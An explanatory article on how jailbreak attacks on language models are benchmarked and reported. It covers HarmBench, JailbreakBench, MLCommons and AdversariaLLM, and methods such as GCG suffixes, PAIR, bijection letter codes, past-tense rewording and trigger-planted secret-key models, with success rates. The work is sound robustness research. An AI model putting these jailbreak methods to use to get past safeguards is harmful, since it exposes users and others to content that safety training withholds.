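For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fixed the requests, the classifier and the response length, and always took each model's most probable next token. This let them compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. But HarmBench does not track how much compute the attacker uses, as *AdversariaLLM* points out. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on HarmBench requests, while Beyer and colleagues ran it for 250. Both groups could report the result as GCG's success rate on HarmBench.

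*JailbreakBench* fixes the system prompts, chat templates and judge, but not the attack code, because an attack on one defence may have to work differently from an attack on another. Teams submit their prompts, the model's responses and the verdicts to a public archive, so anyone can check a claimed success. A leaderboard lists the access each attack needed and its average number of queries, though the average can be misread. For GCG on Llama 2 7B with a perplexity filter, the leaderboard gives 12.8 million queries, next to a note that the attack uses 256,000. The larger figure is probably the total for all 100 requests divided by the number of successes.

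Rates from these two benchmarks are not comparable with each other either, because the benchmarks use different response lengths and different judges. JailbreakBench tested judges on 300 labelled responses and chose a prompted Llama 3 70B, which agreed with people 91% of the time, compared with 78% for HarmBench's classifier.

The AdversariaLLM toolbox lets users choose the requests, attack, budget and judge, so it helps comparison mainly through its records. For every step of an attack, it stores the exact tokens the model received, the responses, each judge's scores, the loss, the time and the FLOPs. If one team counts a success at any of 250 steps and another counts only the last step, either can use these records to recompute the other's rate by its own rule. Without the records, a team may have to repeat the experiment, as Chouldechova and colleagues did to compare GCG with Generation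 Exploitation.

### A benchmark with a built-in baseline

The MLCommons benchmark holds the most factors constant. Maple and colleagues used the same settings and judge to measure the models with and without attacks. They also chose the models by a rule, taking the most downloaded open-weight chat models on one hosting service, with at most one per developer in each size class.

The paired measurements show that the attacks' effect varied by type of harm. For violent crimes, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.6% (three of 192) to 16.7% under attack. For privacy, the share under attack was higher, at 20.6%, but it had risen only from 17.7%.

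Subtracting the baseline does not remove the judge's errors. On a set of human-labelled responses, the benchmark's automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than the benchmark's own, so these error rates can't be used to correct the published figures.

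Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each model relative to a reference model. A "Good" grade means the model's rate of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times the reference model's. If the reference model's rate were 20%, models with rates of 11% and 29% would both be "Good".

The benchmark is a black-box test, so it runs no gradient-based attack on the models themselves. Its secret list may include suffixes optimised on some other model, but the results for those would only be transfer rates. This gap matters because all eight tested models have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run GCG on them directly.

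Successive versions of the benchmark are not comparable either. The average gap between the baseline and the rate under attack was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

### Reporting the whole curve

A common benchmark may be unnecessary if papers report enough for readers to compare results themselves. Ehghaghi et al. and He et al., for example, publish the success rate at every budget up to their limit. If one team stops GCG after 200 steps and another after 500, readers can use this data to compare both at 200 steps.

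Beyer and colleagues estimate that generating a response at every step of GCG adds only about 1% to the computation. Judging the responses takes additional computation.

The curve also needs a stated counting rule. Suppose the response to one request is harmful only at step 100. AdversariaLLM's published curve is cumulative, so it would count that request as a success from step 100 onward. A curve based only on the current suffix would count it as a success only at step 100. Comparing the two kinds of curve is the same mistake as comparing an any-of-K rate with a one-shot rate.

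### Reporting many configurations

A curve still describes only one version of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) proposed that researchers report every configuration they test. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three persuasion templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. They also ran 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. All the tests used the same 100 HarmBench requests.

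| Attack and model | Best configuration | Average configuration | At least one configuration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The last column, which they call union coverage, is 18 to 33 points above the best single configuration because different configurations succeed on different requests. They also propose a measure of how unusual the best result is:

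variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

For PAIR on Mistral, this is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.42. A value near zero would mean that the best configuration is typical.

Both measures depend heavily on which configurations the researchers include. Three of the nine PAIR configurations had only one round of refinement, and their low success rates pull the average down. Among the three configurations with three rounds, the average is 59% and the sensitivity is only 0.14. Union coverage also grows with the number of configurations, since each one is another attempt. On Llama 3.1 8B, 36 configurations of bijection learning together reached 43%. Beyer and colleagues had reached 46% on the same model by sending each plain HarmBench request 50 times. The judges and requests may differ, but the comparison suggests that repetition alone could explain much of the gain. Repeating the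 best configuration 36 times would settle this, but Maple, Kumar and Tapwal did not run that control.

The bijection results also lack a baseline without an attack. On all three models, the best configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so the "coded" request was plain text preceded by examples. It is therefore unclear how much the attack contributed.

One objection is that papers should report the best configuration, because a real attacker would use it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that this configuration matters, but reply that a defender who plans only for it will miss requests that succeed only under other configurations. Listing each configuration's success rate doesn't solve this, because the rates don't show how much the sets of successful requests overlap. Two configurations that each succeed on 50% of requests could together cover anything from 50% to 100%.

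They did not test GCG, where 36 configurations, each with 500 steps of 512 candidates, would take about 9.2 million candidate evaluations per request. They concede that testing every configuration may be impractical and ask researchers only to report all the ones they ran. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because readers could then see whether a published rate came from the only configuration tried or from the best of many.

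### Starting with tasks a program can check

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreak tests mix the problem of deciding what a model should refuse, on which developers and cultures differ, with the problem of measuring whether an attacker can change the model's behaviour. They want some research to study the second problem alone, using tasks with an exact test of success. For example, a program can check whether a response contains a slur much more reliably than it can judge whether a response is harmful.

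They also suggest fine-tuning a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, so no judge is needed. This design also shows why an attack failed. Suppose GCG recovers the key from 30 of 100 such models, each with a trigger short enough to fit in the suffix. The other 70 are failures of the search, because a working suffix exists in every case. With ordinary harmful requests, a failure could also mean that no working suffix exists.

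Researchers who tested image classifiers had a similar check. They let the attacker change the image without limit, and if the attack still failed, they knew the test was flawed. This check doesn't work for language models because automated attacks on them often fail even with no limit on the text.

They also suggest scoring attacks by how much each attack raises the probability of a target string, such as an agreement to help. This is riskier because, as Zhu and colleagues found, a reply can begin with the target string and still not fulfil the request.

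Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tasks may widen the gap between research and real attacks. People found that rewriting harmful requests in the past tense jailbroke most leading models, a weakness automated attacks had missed. Some image classifiers that resisted tiny pixel changes failed when the colours changed. Schwinn and colleagues respond that simple tasks should complement realistic tests, since not every study has to cover the whole problem. Simple tasks work well for comparing search algorithms but less well for comparing chatbots, because recovering a planted key does not show how a model handles a request for help with a crime.

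### Objections to a common standard

Maple and colleagues warn that training a model on open prompts, or tuning it to an open judge, can raise its score without making it more robust. They therefore keep the MLCommons attack prompts secret and give authorised auditors access under controlled conditions, which means outsiders can't rerun the test. The JailbreakBench team publishes its prompts so that others can reproduce results and train defences, but a model may do well on the archived prompts because it has seen them in training.

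Secrecy matters less for GCG, because it searches for a new suffix each time. But developers can still train a model to avoid the usual target strings, as Mazeika and colleagues did with R2D2. A standard for gradient-based attacks could therefore use public code but keep some of the requests and targets private.

Adaptive attacks are harder to standardise because each one is built for a particular defence. JailbreakBench lets attackers adapt but keeps the requests and judge fixed, so others can check their successes, though the effort behind them can still differ. Schwinn and colleagues expect few independent teams to attack language-model defences. Adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, but each attempt on a language model takes far more time and computation. A reasonable compromise is to report separate results for a standard attack that others can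 repeat and for the strongest adaptive attack, along with the effort the adaptive attack took.

Saving the prompts, responses and verdicts from an existing run takes little extra work, but full reporting can also require running more seeds, requests or configurations, which can multiply the computation. A small team may not have enough compute for these runs, but it can still state what it did not test.

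Rough rates are enough to show that an attack works or that a defence has failed badly. They do most harm when researchers use them to rank models or defences that are close together. Other fields may have made progress with imperfect metrics, but the closest precedent is research on image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues blame poor evaluation there for a decade in which most new heuristic defences turned out to be flawed, often under attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

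### One claim, rewritten

Take the invented claim "the model resists 95% of GCG attacks". To reproduce it or compare it with another result, a reader needs to know:

- the model's exact version and number format, its system prompt and chat template, and any filters around it
- the set of requests, and the selection rule if the team used only part of it
- the attack code, target strings and suffix length, the source model, and whether each request had its own suffix
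- the numbers of steps, candidates and seeds
- the number of responses per request, their temperature and maximum length, and the rule for combining them
- the criteria for success, and the judge's error rates on this model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend
- the result for unchanged requests with the same number of responses
- any other configurations the team tried
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
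- the outcome for each request, so that others can compare models request by request.

With invented details, the claim might become:

> We ran GCG on version 2 of Model M, using its 16-bit weights, default system prompt and official chat template, with no outside filters. We used all 200 self-contained text requests in HarmBench and optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each on Model M itself. Each search used HarmBench's target string, one seed and 500 steps of 512 candidates. We sampled one response to each final suffix at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 512 tokens. Two people read all 200 responses and counted a success if the response gave specific help with the request. The attack succeeded on 10 requests (5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.0%). The suffixes from step 250 succeeded on 6. Without a suffix, 2 requests succeeded, and both also succeeded under attack. With 50 responses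 per request, we confirmed at least one success on 46 requests under attack and on 30 without a suffix. The model refused 9 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. We tried no other GCG configuration. We have published our code and grading criteria, and auditors can see every prompt, response and verdict.

The original 95% remains the one-shot resistance rate, but the resistance rate against a persistent attacker would be at most 77%. GCG got the model to answer eight requests that it did not answer in the single unattacked attempt. Another team could now repeat the experiment or run it on a different model. A repeat might not produce exactly 10 successes, since a new seed and new responses would change some outcomes, but 15 would still be consistent with the original result.
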